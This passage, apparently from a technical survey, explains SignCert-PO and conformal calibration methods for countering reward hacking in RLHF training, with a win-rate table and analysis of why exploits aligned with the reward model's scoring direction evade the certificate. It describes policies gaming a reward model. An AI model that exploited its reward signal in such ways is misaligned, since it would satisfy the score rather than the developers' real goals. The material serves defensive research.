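SignCert-PO, the method of Ono and colleagues, computes a new certificate for every answer in every training batch and needs no new labels. The certificate is the radius Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖ from the first section, the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would flip the sign of an answer's advantage A. Because this layer is linear, changing its weights by a vector v changes the advantage by v · (h − h̄). The size of that change is at most ‖v‖ · ‖h − h̄‖, so the sign can flip only if ‖v‖ is at least Δ.

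The algorithm changes one step of ordinary training:

1. The policy draws a group of answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm computes Δ for every answer in the batch.
3. It sets a threshold ε at a chosen quantile of these radii, for example the 40th percentile.
4. It multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ and updates the policy as usual.

An answer with a radius of 2ε keeps half its advantage, and one with a radius of ε has no effect on the update. If the radius is below ε, the factor is negative, so the update moves the answer's probability in the opposite direction. When ε is set at the 40th percentile of the radii, this happens to 40% of the answers.

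Ono and colleagues measured how often gold models preferred the trained policy's response to a human-written one. Dr. GRPO is the same training without the radius. The fourth column shows the best of three other methods for countering reward hacking.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | Best other method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
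| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO's gains are large in the first and fifth rows. In the second row it did slightly worse than plain training, and in the others its lead over the best alternative is within the variation between seeds. It added almost nothing to the training time. When Ono and colleagues reduced β to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. They also chose the settings for every method by the gold model's win rate, which developers without a gold model could not do.

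The true reward does not appear anywhere in the formula for Δ, and a little algebra shows what the radius measures instead. If u is the vector of weights in the last layer, then A = u · (h − h̄), so

Δ = ‖u‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between u and h − h̄. The radius is large when an answer differs from its group mainly in the direction that the reward model scores. An exploit that differs from the other answers in exactly that direction gets the largest possible radius, and optimization favours such answers because they raise the score most efficiently.

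In the earlier group of three ordinary answers and one exploit, for example, all four representations lie on one line, so all four answers have the same radius. SignCert-PO therefore multiplies their advantages by the same factor and can't treat the exploit as less reliable than the rest.

The certificate also covers only changes to the last layer. Ono and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, when all the parameters can change, a change of the same size or smaller is enough to flip the sign. Their evidence that the radius is useful comes from experiments, in which the sign of the advantage matched the gold model's more often for answers with a larger radius. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO and fell toward 50% without it.

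### The price of renewal

All the conformal methods need labels that developers can trust. C-GRPO used 38,400 sampled answers for its six calibrations on each benchmark, and a program marked them. This took 6.6% of the training time when the researchers generated the answers in large batches, and 36% to 47% with the default settings of the released code. People would have to mark open-ended responses, and they could judge a yes-or-no loss much more easily than the numerical true reward that an interval for |r − R| requires.

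Repeated certificates also need more data than a single one. C-GRPO calibrates five thresholds six times, so guaranteeing that all 30 hold at once requires dividing α by 30. An α of 12% becomes 0.4%, and at that level split conformal prediction needs at least 249 calibration examples to give any useful threshold, but Fayyazi and colleagues used 200.

Methods that reuse old labels replace some of this labelling with probability ratios, but Pournaderi shows that weighting makes a calibration set behave like a smaller one. To a good approximation, the set's size is divided by the average ratio w over the new policy's most upweighted responses, taking just enough of them to make up a share α of its output. In the three-answer example with α = 0.1, this average is 4.7 at β = 2, so 10,000 labelled answers behave like about 2,100. At β = 1 the average is 256, and they behave like about 39.

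Pournaderi proves that for any method of setting the threshold, there are cases where the error in coverage is at least on the order of √(C · α(1 − α)/n), as if the sample had shrunk by a factor of C. A policy 10 nats from its reference has a C of at least 22,000, so in such cases a million labels would be equivalent to about 45.

Prinster and colleagues argue that the assumption of a safe starting policy is weaker than it sounds, because the starting policy only needs a level of risk that the developers are willing to accept. For a reward model, the reference policy is the natural choice, since the original audit already measured the reward model's errors under that policy. But if the audit missed a common failure, the method will preserve a level of risk that the developers never meant to accept.

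Small steps also take time. Suppose no response can become more than ten times as likely from one round to the next. If the reference policy gives a useful answer once in a million draws, training needs at least six rounds, each with a new calibration, before the policy can give that answer half the time. The same limit would slow an exploit that started equally rare, giving the developers several chances to find it while it was still uncommon.
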